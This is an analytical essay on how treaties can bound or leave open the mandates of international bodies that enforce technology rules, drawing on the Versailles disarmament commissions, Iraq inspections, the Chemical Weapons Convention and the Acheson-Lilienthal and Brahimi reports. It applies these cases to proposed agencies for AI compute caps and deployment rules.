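# Bounded and Open-Ended Mandates for International Bodies That Enforce Technology Rules

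## What an enforcement mandate contains and how it can be limited

When states agree on rules for a dangerous technology, they sometimes create an international body to enforce them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does similar work on chemical weapons. A body's mandate is the legal instruction that sets its task, powers and duration, and it is usually part of the treaty that founds the body. The drafters can write a bounded mandate, which limits the task, the means, the permitted responses or the time, or an open-ended one, which has no end date and no test for when the work is complete. They would face the same choice with any of the bodies that researchers and campaigners have proposed for artificial intelligence (AI).

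### Delegation, verification and enforcement

In many treaties, the parties make commitments and monitor one another as best they can, without creating an international body. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, distinguish such commitments from delegation, in which states authorise an international body, or other states, to make decisions and take actions that affect them. They write that how much a state gives up depends on the legal effect of the body's decisions and on the body's independence. A state gives up much more to a permanent staff that issues binding orders than to a committee of ambassadors that makes recommendations.

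Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, built a data set from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, most often settling disputes. States turn to outside bodies more often when enforcement is hard, the future is uncertain, and the parties are many and varied. A treaty on advanced AI would probably meet all of those conditions.

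"Enforcement" can mean both checking for violations and responding to them, and a drafter has to keep these two jobs apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the first job verification and defines it as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. Suppose three states share a lake, ban boat engines above 50 horsepower on it, and set up a lake office. An inspector from the office verifies compliance by measuring the engines in a harbour, and finds one of 80 horsepower. The office could then enforce the ban by fining the owner, or the other two states could enforce it by closing their harbours to boats from the owner's country.

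The lake office could have the power to measure but not to punish, as real bodies often do. The IAEA, for example, does not apply export controls on nuclear goods. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that those controls belong to states and to arrangements among them, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But some verification equipment could also be used for enforcement. A device that records what a computer chip is doing might also be able to switch the chip off. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such tools and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

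### Four limits

States can limit the lake office in four ways. They can limit its task to measuring engines, excluding fishing, pollution and the rivers upstream. They can limit its means by funding only two inspectors and letting them enter public harbours but not private boathouses. They can limit its permitted responses by allowing it to report a breach and fine the owner up to a fixed sum, but never to seize a boat. And they can limit its time by closing the office after ten years unless the three governments renew it.

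Each limit is independent of the rest. An office with a permanent charter can have a very narrow task, and an office that closes in two years can have the power to seize every boat on the lake in the meantime. So the word "bounded" gives a reader of a draft very little until someone says which limit the drafter has in mind. (A limit on means is the easiest to impose by accident. If the task is broad and the budget small, part of the task goes undone, and nobody has decided which part.)

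### Two senses of "indefinite"

Critics sometimes call a mandate indefinite, meaning either that it has no end date or that its drafters left its content undefined. An instruction to measure boat engines above 50 horsepower, with no closing date, could run for a century, but every boat owner would know what the office may do. If the office were instead told to "take all measures needed to keep the lake safe" until the end of next year, its mandate would have a fixed end date but would not define which measures it covers.

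The lack of an end date and undefined content are therefore separate problems with different remedies. An expiry date or a scheduled review would address the fear that the horsepower limit will outlive its purpose, but tighter wording would not. Tighter wording is the remedy if the fear is that the office will start regulating fishing, since an end date would only shorten the period in which it could do so.

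A single mandate can have both features. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), in force since 1948, lists 22 functions, the last of which is "generally to take all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization" (International Court of Justice, 1996). That objective is the highest possible level of health for all peoples.

### Four durations

A treaty, a rule in it, the body that monitors compliance with that rule, and the body's right to inspect can each expire on a different date. People who argue about whether "the agreement" should expire are often talking about different ones of these four.

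| What ends | At the lake | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty | All three states agree to end it | No duties under the treaty; duties under other international law continue |
| The rule | The 50-horsepower limit lapses after ten years | An office with nothing to measure until states agree on a new limit |
| The body | The office closes after five years | The limit still binds, and each state must watch the others itself |
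| The inspection right | The right to enter harbours lapses after seven years | The limit still binds and the office still exists, but it depends on what boat owners choose to report |

The inspection right is probably the most dangerous to overlook, because the rule and the body still appear intact on paper after it lapses. A state that leaves a treaty normally loses all four at once. Under Article 44 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that governs how other treaties work, a party's right to withdraw applies to the whole treaty unless the text or the parties provide otherwise. By default, then, a state that only wants to end inspections must give up everything else too, so drafters who want to allow separate exits have to write them into the treaty.

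### What the law supplies when the text is silent

The Vienna Convention also sets default rules for how treaties end. Article 54 allows a treaty to end, or a party to withdraw, either as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no clause on termination or withdrawal, Article 56 allows a party to withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and the party must give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 55, a treaty does not lapse merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force. A treaty that does not address its own termination therefore creates a mandate with no end date, which a single state can keep in force by refusing to consent to ending it.

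Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty because of a "fundamental change of circumstances", but only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how these articles would apply to a treaty that limits AI development. He thinks Article 62 would likely apply if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the treaty's members. This seems too hopeful, because the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and Finke has described this one before any such treaty exists. A government that wants to be able to leave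 in that event should ask for a withdrawal clause that names it.

Gaps in an organisation's powers work differently, and the leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). After a series of attacks on its agents, the United Nations asked whether it could claim reparation from a responsible state, both for its own losses and on behalf of the victims. Its Charter gave it no express power to claim for victims. The Court held that it had the power anyway, because an organisation has the powers that are "essential to the performance of its duties", even if the text omits them. The Court reasoned that the United Nations had to send agents into dangerous places, and that an agent who depended on a home government for protection would not be independent of that government. In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*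 (1949), Hackworth was equally sure that no such power existed, and thought that the majority had reached its conclusion by assuming that the missions needed it.

The WHO later tested the limits of this reasoning when it asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In its *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the Court decided by eleven votes to three that it could not answer, because the question lay outside the WHO's activities. The Court explained that international organisations do not have the general competence that states have. They have the powers that their founders gave them for particular purposes, which lawyers call the principle of speciality. The WHO could deal with the health effects of a nuclear explosion without knowing whether the explosion was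 lawful, because the effects would be the same either way. Even the clause about "all necessary action" did not bring the question within its powers. The Court also looked for a settled practice by which members had accepted a wider role, and found none.

Roughly, a body can acquire unwritten powers but not unwritten purposes. The definition of its task therefore matters, because the broader the task, the more powers someone can call essential to it. An office ordered to measure engines could plausibly claim a right to lift an engine cover, while one ordered to keep the lake safe could argue for much more. The 1996 opinion also repeats an older ruling, on a commission that managed the Danube, that such a body may use its functions to the full "in so far as the Statute does not impose restrictions upon it". If states want to withhold a power that the task might seem to need, it is safest to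 say so in the text.

### The case for each kind of mandate

The first argument for limits is that they make states more likely to sign an agreement and then comply with it. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and so to prefer agreements that leave them a plausible way out; if an agreement leaves them too little control over their own affairs, they become more likely to break it. A fixed term also has the advantage that nobody can dispute whether the end date has come. Members that restrict a useful technology forgo some of its benefits, and they continue to do so after the reason for the restriction has gone unless something forces them to review it. A defined task and a closed list of responses address a different worry, that the body will expand its own work and powers.

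Supporters of open-ended mandates reply that a danger need not end when a treaty does. Finke himself, who recommends a fixed initial period, concedes that developers who expect a limit to lapse will use the remaining time to prepare, and that the date gives anyone with an interest in the outcome a moment to press governments on renewal. Narrow powers have costs too. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, charge states with having let people suffer in Bosnia, Rwanda and Congo because they would not give peacekeepers the authority and capacity to act. And a body may need years to become useful. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, relay a chronology of the IAEA: founded in 1957, a first safeguards document in 1961, a leading part in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons from 1968, and stronger inspection powers in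 1997. Had its founders given it ten years, it would have closed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 existed. (The critics whom Maas and Villalobos cite use the same dates to argue that an AI body built on this pattern would be too slow.)

### Compute, training caps and deployment rules

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that proposals for AI agreements mostly rely on controlling hardware. Developers train an AI model by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and the processing power this takes is called compute. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the speed of the machines in FLOP per second. Chips that sustain 10^19 FLOP per second reach a total of 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) in about 116 days, and twice as many chips reach it in 58. A limit on total FLOP therefore does not limit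 speed, so drafters have to specify which one a rule covers.

A training cap is an agreed upper limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. Developers may not exceed it, whereas they may cross the compute thresholds in some domestic laws if they take on extra duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts those thresholds at around 10^26 FLOP. Finke notes that even a strict cap would not stop progress, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models that fit under it.

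A deployment rule governs how people release, use or monitor a system after training. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers may deploy a powerful model widely only after someone has evaluated its risks to international security and found them manageable. Deciding what is "manageable" takes judgement, whereas checking a cap takes only counting, even if the counting is hard, so a deployment rule is more likely to leave the body with an undefined task. It also gives the body work for as long as the model stays in use. For both kinds of rule, Baker and colleagues warn that proof that a model stayed below some number of operations or some test score does not establish that the rule reduces the danger it was written for.

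### The AI bodies that people have proposed

Maas and Villalobos's review sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. Most involve little or no enforcement: scientific panels, forums for political agreement, emergency response, joint research laboratories, and schemes to share AI's benefits. Another would coordinate national regulation. The model for enforcing standards or restrictions is among the most popular, and is usually proposed as an "IAEA for AI".

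Even within that model, the proposed mandates have little in common. Maas and Villalobos report that Chesterman wants an agency with "a clear and limited normative agenda", a graduated approach to enforcement, and a red line at weapons that lack meaningful human control and systems that could escape control. Turchin and colleagues go furthest, describing an agency "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an agency to approve both new training runs above a certain size and the deployment of AI systems, so the same body would apply a cap-like rule and a deployment rule. Trager and colleagues (whom the review files under coordination) propose an organisation that certifies whether countries meet international standards, with trade barriers as the penalty for countries without a certificate. Nindler would allow force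 in extreme cases if the UN Security Council authorised it.

This literature also discusses precedents other than the IAEA, including the UN's civil aviation agency and its climate science panel. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that several authors would rather combine functions from a number of them. It also lists the usual complaints about the nuclear comparison, including the IAEA's own troubles with enforcement and the large role of private companies in AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises a more practical difficulty. It finds that the main international proposals depend on technical tools that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance, such as meters on chips that count compute and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, so a mandate can require a body to verify a cap before anyone has built the means to do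 it.

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would copy the IAEA more closely than most proposals do. It would help to harmonise national rules, might in time audit data centres, and would spread access to AI and its benefits. The last of these duties mirrors the IAEA's statutory duty to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". An agency that both audited and spread benefits would have a mandate that is only partly bounded, because it could finish an audit but could never finish enlarging a contribution to prosperity.

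## Defining the duty: a job with an end or a condition to be kept

A drafter can tell a body to finish a job or to maintain a condition. Suppose the three states on the lake know of 40 boat engines above 50 horsepower. If they order the lake office to see those 40 engines scrapped, its duty ends when the last one is scrapped. If they instead order it to see that no engine above 50 horsepower runs on the lake, the office has to keep checking, because a clean inspection this summer doesn't show that the lake will be clear next summer. This second duty has no natural end, so it lasts until the states no longer want the condition kept, or until a date they picked for some other reason.

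With AI, an order to register every existing data centre above a certain size would be a job with an end, while a training cap is a condition to be kept. Most dangerous technologies call for both, because a state that has destroyed its weapons can build new ones. So the drafter also has to decide who declares the job finished and who keeps watch afterwards. States have tried to move from a job to a lasting condition with Germany after 1919, with Iraq after 1991, and with chemical weapons since 1997.

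### The bargain of 1919

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned German tanks, submarines, poison gas and military aircraft. These limits had no end date, but the Allies disagreed about how long to check compliance. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, recounts that the French prime minister refused to sign if the disarmament clauses were temporary. The British and Americans wanted the inspectors to leave at some point. The American delegation knew that the Senate would reject posting US personnel permanently, and both governments thought permanent control incompatible with Germany's eventual entry into the League of Nations. The French accepted a time limit on Allied control in exchange for a lasting right for the League to supervise Germany.

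Articles 203 to 210 of the Treaty of Versailles, reproduced with notes in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, define the commissions' duty. Three commissions (military, naval and air) supervised the disarmament clauses "for the execution of which a time-limit is prescribed". Germany destroyed the war material and paid the costs. The commissions took delivery of the material, counted it and watched its destruction, and they could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked.

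Article 213, in the U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*, required Germany to assist any investigation that the League's Council considered necessary, for as long as the treaty stayed in force. The Council could make that decision by majority vote. The article listed no tasks and did not require the Council to send investigators.

In *Disarmament in Perspective*, Burns and Urquidi (1968) count 23 time limits in the military terms of the Treaty of Versailles, covering only about half of the conditions. The bans on importing arms and on making tanks or gas had no time limits, and it was unclear who should monitor them while the commissions were at work. Another article stated that Germany "shall" abolish conscription, but did not say when. The Allies complained bitterly in early 1920 that Germany had not yet done so, but Burns and Urquidi think their legal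 position was weak. The drafters could easily have prevented these problems in 1919 by setting a deadline for each task to be completed and assigning each undated condition to a named body.

### Seven years for a job of a few months

The treaty entered into force on 10 January 1920, and its drafters expected the commissions to finish by 31 March that year. The last commission left on 31 January 1927.

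The lack of a starting count was part of the trouble. The German army demobilised without Allied supervision during the nearly seven months between the treaty's signature and its entry into force. Hundreds of thousands of weapons ended up with civilians. Germany claimed to have destroyed others before the inspectors had any right to watch, and the two sides kept disputing the figures. The treaty also left "war material" undefined. Burns and Urquidi quote General Morgan, a British officer on the military commission, asking whether the term covered a field kitchen or an unbored ingot of gun steel.

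Germany still destroyed many weapons. Tanner cites newspaper figures from May 1922 of more than 5.8 million rifles and carbines and 104,000 machine guns. The air commission finished its work that year, but the ban on a German air force was permanent, so the Allies replaced the commission with a smaller Committee of Guarantee. According to *Disarmament Germany* in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, the committee's task was to ensure that German aviation did not infringe the treaty. The Allies had thus changed the duty from a job with an end to a condition to be kept. The committee was weaker than the commission because it needed German permission for most of its inspections. In September 1922 the Allies offered to replace the military and naval commissions in the same way once Germany had settled five outstanding matters. Germany refused, arguing that any lasting supervision belonged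 to the League under Article 213.

France and Belgium then occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, over unpaid reparations. Germany stopped cooperating, and there were almost no inspections for nearly two years. When they resumed with a general inspection in September 1924, the inspectors found that Germany had complied in 95 percent of cases, according to Tanner's figures.

Nobody had settled whether 95 percent compliance was enough. The Germans argued that the Allies had never made withdrawal depend on meeting every provision. The French wanted full compliance before they gave up any control, and one commentator thought they meant the terms "in their widest metaphysical sense".

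British ministers used a looser test, phrased in words that were not in the treaty, and it loosened further over time. Hansard (1925) records Lord Parmoor asking in the House of Lords whether the victors' own commission or an impartial body under the League should decide if Germany was in default. Lord Salisbury, for the government, answered that the commission decided, and that it would leave once Germany's compliance had "so far advanced that a final settlement is assured". In Hansard (1926) the Foreign Secretary, Austen Chamberlain, declined to give a date and told the Commons that the commission had first to bring its task to a "satisfactory conclusion". Hansard records him telling the House in 1928 that the commissions had left because their work was "on the whole satisfactory and adequate".

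Lord Newton complained in the 1925 debate that if French ideas of security prevailed, "these Commissions will be eternal". Friends on the military commission had told him in Berlin in 1921 that its work was practically complete. He blamed much of the delay on senseless German obstruction, but he also thought the Allies would have closed the commissions long before if they, rather than Germany, had been paying for them. The State Department puts the upkeep of the military commission alone at almost 22 million gold marks.

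### The hand-over to the League

The League had meanwhile prepared to take over. Under a scheme that its Council adopted on 27 September 1924, any member government could send the Secretary-General information that seemed to call for an investigation. A committee of serving officers would prepare the investigations and propose a programme of them each year. The Council would then appoint investigators from a list of experts, and every visit had to include at least three of them, of different nationalities. In March 1925 the Council gave the investigators extensive rights of entry and search. In June it wrote to Germany, and to Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria, whose peace treaties contained articles similar to Germany's, to say it trusted them to cooperate. None of the four gave the assurance it wanted.

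The final decisions on the scheme were delayed until December 1926. By then the Locarno agreements of 1925 had eased relations between Germany and its western neighbours, and Germany had joined the League and taken a seat on the Council. On 12 December the Allies and Germany signed a protocol at Geneva. They had settled more than half of the hundred-plus questions open in June 1925. Questions about fortifications and war material would go to further negotiation, and the military commission would leave on 31 January 1927 regardless. Days before the Allies agreed to withdraw the commission, the *Manchester Guardian* had reported, on information from German Social Democrats, that the German military was producing warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. *Momentous Transition*, *Time* magazine's account of the withdrawal, attributed it to a decision to accept a "practical minimum"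 of disarmament.

In Hansard (1927), the British government said that the League Council was now responsible for the "continued observance" of the clauses that Germany had already carried out in full. Germany had not yet met some of the disarmament requirements, and Allied diplomats were still negotiating about those, so neither the League nor the commission, which had gone, was responsible for the unfinished part of the job.

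For example, Germany agreed to demolish 28 fortifications on its eastern border, and the Allies then needed a way to check that it had. They proposed inspection teams, Germany objected, and the two sides settled on visits by individual technical experts, who confirmed the demolition by the middle of 1927. The Allies negotiated for this access even though Article 213 was in force throughout and the Council could have ordered an investigation by majority vote.

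Only one case came before the Council under these rules, concerning Hungary. On 1 January 1928 Austrian customs officers at the frontier station of Szent-Gotthard seized five carloads of machine-gun parts from Italy that the sender had declared as "machine parts". Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia asked the Council to intervene. The Council could not establish where the parts were going, and on 7 June it adopted a resolution regretting that Hungary had not taken its treaty obligations into account. The Council never used the right against Germany, and Burns and Urquidi found that nobody demanded that it do so. When Germany reintroduced conscription in March 1935, the Council condemned the law and did nothing more.

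### Whether the form of the mandate was to blame

A drafter could blame this failure on the design of the institutions. The commissions had inspectors in the country, a list of tasks and a duty to carry them out. The League had none of these, and could investigate only if a majority of its Council chose to. Splitting the work between several bodies also gave reluctant governments an excuse not to act. Marshal Foch, who chaired the Allies' military committee, kept sending complaints about Germany to the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body above the commissions. From 1928 the British representative refused to join the Conference's protests, arguing that supervision was now the League's responsibility. That was probably correct in law, but Britain did not take the complaints to the League either.

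More evidence supports the other reading, that the Allies no longer had the will to use any mandate. They knew about German violations. In January 1930 the head of the British army, General Milne, described eight kinds, including a revived General Staff, experiments with forbidden weapons and, by one British estimate, about 7,000 men trained in 1929 beyond the legal limit. Burns and Urquidi conclude that military attachés and intelligence services uncovered violations about as well as the commissions had. The voting rule did not prevent action either, because a majority could have outvoted Germany.

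The commissions' own record points the same way. Their legal powers in 1923 were the same as in 1921, but in 1921 the Allies had jointly threatened to occupy the Ruhr, and Germany had carried out most of the terms by the autumn. In 1923 two of them did occupy it, over a different grievance, and Britain kept its distance. Inspections stopped. Tanner concludes that the success of forced disarmament depends on the international situation. Burns and Urquidi add that Germany did not step up its illegal work after the commission left, which is hard to square with the idea that the change of mandate was decisive. (They call their findings tentative, and point out that people who break treaties may not leave documents for historians.)

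On balance, lack of will explains the end of supervision better than the form of the mandate does. But the form also mattered, because Article 213 let governments give up supervision without ever deciding to. If they had had a duty to inspect every year, they would have had to cancel an inspection and give a reason. This probably would not have stopped German rearmament, but it would have made the abandonment of supervision visible as it happened.

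### Iraq after 1991

In Iraq, the United Nations gave both duties to the same inspectors. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687 of April 1991. Iraq had to accept the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" of its chemical and biological weapons and of its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and give up its nuclear weapons programme. The Council created a Special Commission to carry out this work and assigned the nuclear part to the head of the IAEA. The same resolution called for plans to monitor Iraq over the long term, which the Council approved that autumn in Resolution 715. This second resolution made the Special Commission more permanent.

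Johan Molander, in a chapter of Tanner's book, describes how the inspectors made a fast start, completing 23 missions to some 120 sites by the end of 1991. By then they had also exposed a secret nuclear weapons programme with three methods of enriching uranium, and had overseen the destruction of 62 ballistic missiles. Molander credits these results to unrestricted inspections, the backing of a united Council, and intelligence from sources other than Iraq.

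He also points out that the mandate's aim made the job hard to finish. The Council wanted to remove any possibility that Iraq would resume its weapons programs, so the list covered research facilities, components and equipment with civilian uses as well as weapons. Inspectors can confirm that no missiles remain, but a country with engineers and chemical plants always has some capacity to start again. A job that was meant to end therefore included a condition that had to be kept indefinitely.

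Iraq made the inspectors' job harder by secretly destroying many of its weapons in 1991. As in Germany, the inspectors then had to reconcile past stocks with remnants and incomplete records. They left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. The Council set up a successor commission a year later, and its inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003, when they withdrew just before the American-led invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. So for more than a decade, a large part of the job was done but nobody could certify it, even though sanctions relief depended on that certification.

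In June 2007, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1762, which ended the inspection mandates of both the successor commission and the IAEA under the earlier resolutions. Fourteen members voted in favour. Russia abstained, complaining that the resolution left open whether Iraq still had banned weapons. The vote ended both the disarmament job and the monitoring, four years after the fall of the government they were meant for. Iraq remained bound by its disarmament obligations, and the Council did not lift the special restrictions on its weapons and nuclear work until December 2010.

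### Chemical weapons: both duties from the start

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has best handled the transition from a job with an end to a condition to be kept. The condition is that members never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Members that possessed such weapons also took on the job of destroying them on a timetable. They had to destroy 1 percent of the most dangerous category within three years of entry into force, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of it within ten, by April 2007. They could obtain extensions until April 2012.

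Russia and the United States, which had declared by far the largest stocks, both missed the final 2012 deadline. The other members let them continue under closer reporting, and Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. A deadline for a job differs from an end date for a mandate because a state that misses the deadline must still destroy its stocks, and the body that supervises the destruction remains. Had the convention instead closed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 2012, its inspections would have ended before the two largest stocks were destroyed.

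The organisation could certify completion because its members had declared their stocks at the outset and its inspectors had watched the destruction. The total of more than 72,000 tonnes covers declared weapons only, and a member can conceal others, as Syria evidently did after joining in 2013. The organisation had been inspecting ordinary chemical plants since its early years, so when the last declared stock was gone, it could shift its attention from destroying old weapons to preventing new ones without negotiating a new mandate.

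The comparison with Germany and Iraq is imperfect because both had lost wars. Tanner argues that coercion keeps such arrangements from becoming lasting agreements, and the Germans resented a disarmament that the victors did not share. The convention binds all its members to the same ban. An AI treaty that states joined freely would be closer to the convention in this respect, though there might be no stock of weapons to count down to zero.

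### Three questions for a draft

A drafter who gives a body a job with an end should be able to say who will certify that the job is complete, on what evidence, and what duty remains afterwards.

The mandate should name the certifying office and separate its finding from any decision to tolerate a shortfall. Salisbury told the Lords that the inspecting commission decided whether Germany had complied, but in the end governments bypassed the commission and made a bargain. Governments may have good reasons to accept 95 percent compliance. If they want that power, the mandate can let them close the job by publishing a list of exceptions and naming who will pursue each one.

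The draft's rules on evidence need a dated starting inventory, definitions of what counts, and a rule for items that a state says it destroyed without witnesses. They must also specify whether inspectors test a result ("no prohibited weapons remain") or a procedure ("the inspectors have visited these sites and reviewed these records"). Inspectors can never quite prove the result, so an honest state may wait years for a certificate, as Iraq in effect did over its chemical stockpile. They can complete the procedure, but a state that hides things well will pass. The procedure seems the better test where inspections continue afterwards, because a mistaken certificate is then easier to correct.

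The remaining duty needs a named holder from the day of the certificate, with the verb "shall" wherever the states actually want inspections. For the lake office, the three governments could write:

> The office shall supervise the scrapping of the 40 engines listed in the annex by 1 June 2030. The chief inspector shall certify completion after seeing each engine scrapped, and shall list any that remain unaccounted for. The office shall continue to search for those engines. From the date of the certificate it shall also inspect every public harbour at least once a year, whether or not anyone has complained.

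Boat owners who have kept the rule will find the last sentence irritating, and Newton would have sided with them. The governments could reduce the number of visits after several years without violations, as long as the text still required some visits.

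## Matching the duty to staff, money and access

The lake office now has a duty to inspect every public harbour at least once a year. Suppose the lake has 300 harbours and the office has two inspectors, who can each visit 100 in a season. They will miss 100 harbours every year. The inspectors will choose which ones to miss, rather than the governments, and outsiders will not be able to tell an engine that nobody measured from one that passed.

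Before the states sign, a drafter can check whether the body will have the staff its duty needs, the money to pay them, and access to sites, machines and records. Having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. In 1923 the Allied commissions still had officers in Germany, at German expense, but they inspected almost nothing because Germany did not cooperate.

### Whether capacity has to come first

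On one view, a body should accept only duties it can carry out. If it accepts more, states may drop their own precautions because they trust checks that nobody is making. And when a violation is discovered at a site nobody visited, the governments that kept the budget small can blame the inspectors.

One objection is that capacity often follows the mandate. Finance ministries will not pay for inspectors who have no inspections to carry out. The IAEA would never have issued its first safeguards document if its founders had waited for a trained inspectorate. A strict rule that capacity must come first would also let a state that dislikes a mandate block it by withholding money or specialists. Such a rule would be harder to follow in emergencies. In ISHR's *UN80 WS2 Joint NGO Submission* (2026), human rights groups told the United Nations that their mandates often respond to fast-moving crises,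 which rarely leave time for long preparation.

The reply works best for staff, because a body with a budget can hire people within a year or two. It is weaker for instruments that nobody has built yet. It is weakest for access, because a state that wants an agreement has the most reason to grant access before the others have signed.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, led a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, did most of its work. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they started from the usual idea that states would promise not to build atomic bombs and inspectors would check that they complied. They concluded unanimously that a system relying on inspection and similar police methods offered no prospect of security.

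Their argument starts from the fact that producing atomic power and making a bomb require the same mines and much the same plants for most of the process. If nations may run those plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to judge the purpose of an activity that is itself lawful. They can't do this reliably by looking at any single stage, so they would have to watch every stage.

The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working.

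Such inspectors would also be hard to find. They would need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search intelligently for a method they had never heard of. But the consultants doubted that able scientists would spend their careers on the "immense and dreary task" of auditing and looking for bad faith. Every visit would imply, in front of the host nation's own citizens, that the host might be dishonest. Each nation would also suspect its rivals, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start secret work.

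*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore changed the task, proposing an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out all the dangerous work itself. The authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the refineries and production plants, and do the research on explosives. Nations and companies could run safer operations, such as research reactors, under licence and with light inspection.

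This would leave far less to inspect. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* states the general principle that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to tell whether a lawful one is being run unlawfully. The Authority could also choose plant designs that were easy to audit, and its engineers could notice irregularities while giving technical advice. The consultants expected to need large-scale inspection only for raw materials. Acheson's committee agreed, and its covering letter in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) contrasts this kind of agency with one that has "merely police-like powers".

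Nobody has tested the plan. The United States presented a version of it to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union would not accept the penalties added to that version. The consultants' plan would in effect have made up for a shortage of staff by requiring more access than any government has yet granted.

The consultants were wrong to think that inspection without ownership was close to worthless. The IAEA has inspected nationally owned plants for decades, and most of the states it inspects have not built bombs. But the consultants were right that inspectors can miss what they do not know to look for. Iraq ran its secret enrichment programme while the agency was inspecting the sites that Iraq had declared.

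### The Brahimi report: no mandate without the means

The United Nations faced this problem again in peacekeeping. After its forces failed to stop mass killings in Rwanda and at Srebrenica in the 1990s, Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a panel led by Lakhdar Brahimi, a former foreign minister of Algeria, to review peace operations. The panel's report, published in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 21 August 2000 from the Secretary-General* (2000), describes how impossible mandates arise. Peace negotiators promise tasks without knowing what soldiers need to perform them. The Security Council then makes the wording vague to reach consensus. UN staff cut their estimates to what they think the Council will accept, which sets them up to fail and take the blame.

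The panel proposed instead that UN staff first tell the Council what the task really required. The Council would then draft its resolution but wait to adopt it until the Secretary-General had secured firm commitments of troops and other essential support from member states. Without those commitments, the mission would not go ahead, because a force too small to keep the peace would raise people's hopes and then disappoint them.

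The panel also distinguished the power to act from a duty to act. It thought peacekeepers who witness violence against civilians should be presumed to have authority to stop it, within their means. It was wary of a general mandate to protect civilians, because hundreds of thousands were at risk in the mission areas and the forces there could protect only a small fraction. The panel wrote that such a mandate had to come with the specific resources to carry it out. The equivalent for a technology body is to let inspectors act on any violation they find without promising that they will find every one.

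The Council did not quite accept the procedure. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Working Group on the Brahimi Report* (2000) includes a draft resolution, which the Council adopted that November. In it, the Council undertook to establish a mission first and to ask the Secretary-General to start implementing it once he had firm commitments. It could also give him planning mandates to prepare a mission early. The resolution calls for a traditional operation to deploy within 30 days of its founding resolution, and a complex one within 90, so if the Council adopts a founding resolution before it has troops, the time spent finding them counts against the deadline.

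Each order has a drawback. While a resolution is still a draft, no government can claim to have acted, which puts pressure on all of them to find troops. But people may die in the meantime, and the panel blamed the scale of the genocide in Rwanda partly on the failure to use or reinforce the force already there. The Council's version gives officials authority to start work, but the mission may then be authorized and have no troops.

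The two-stage version probably suits an AI inspectorate better. Governments can pledge troops before a vote because their armies already have them, but few people have inspected a data centre for an international body, so somebody has to recruit and train inspectors first. States can still provide money and access in advance. A treaty could require each state, when it ratifies, to pay its first year's contribution and submit a list of its large data centres, and could delay the body's inspection duty until enough states had done so.

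In 1999 the Council unexpectedly told the United Nations to run the civil administrations of Kosovo and East Timor. The panel also noticed that if UN staff did not prepare for more such work, they would do it badly when it came, but if they prepared well, governments would ask them to do it more often. Because governments can respond to a body's capacity by giving it new duties, a drafter who wants a narrow body should limit its task as well as its budget.

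### What the UN found in its own mandates

A quarter of a century later, UN officials counted how often governments set tasks without paying for them. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, states that the organisation's main bodies have issued more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements containing mandates since 1946. The 2026 budget papers cite nearly 4,000 such documents as the basis for current work. More than 85 percent of these contain no instructions for reviewing or ending the mandates.

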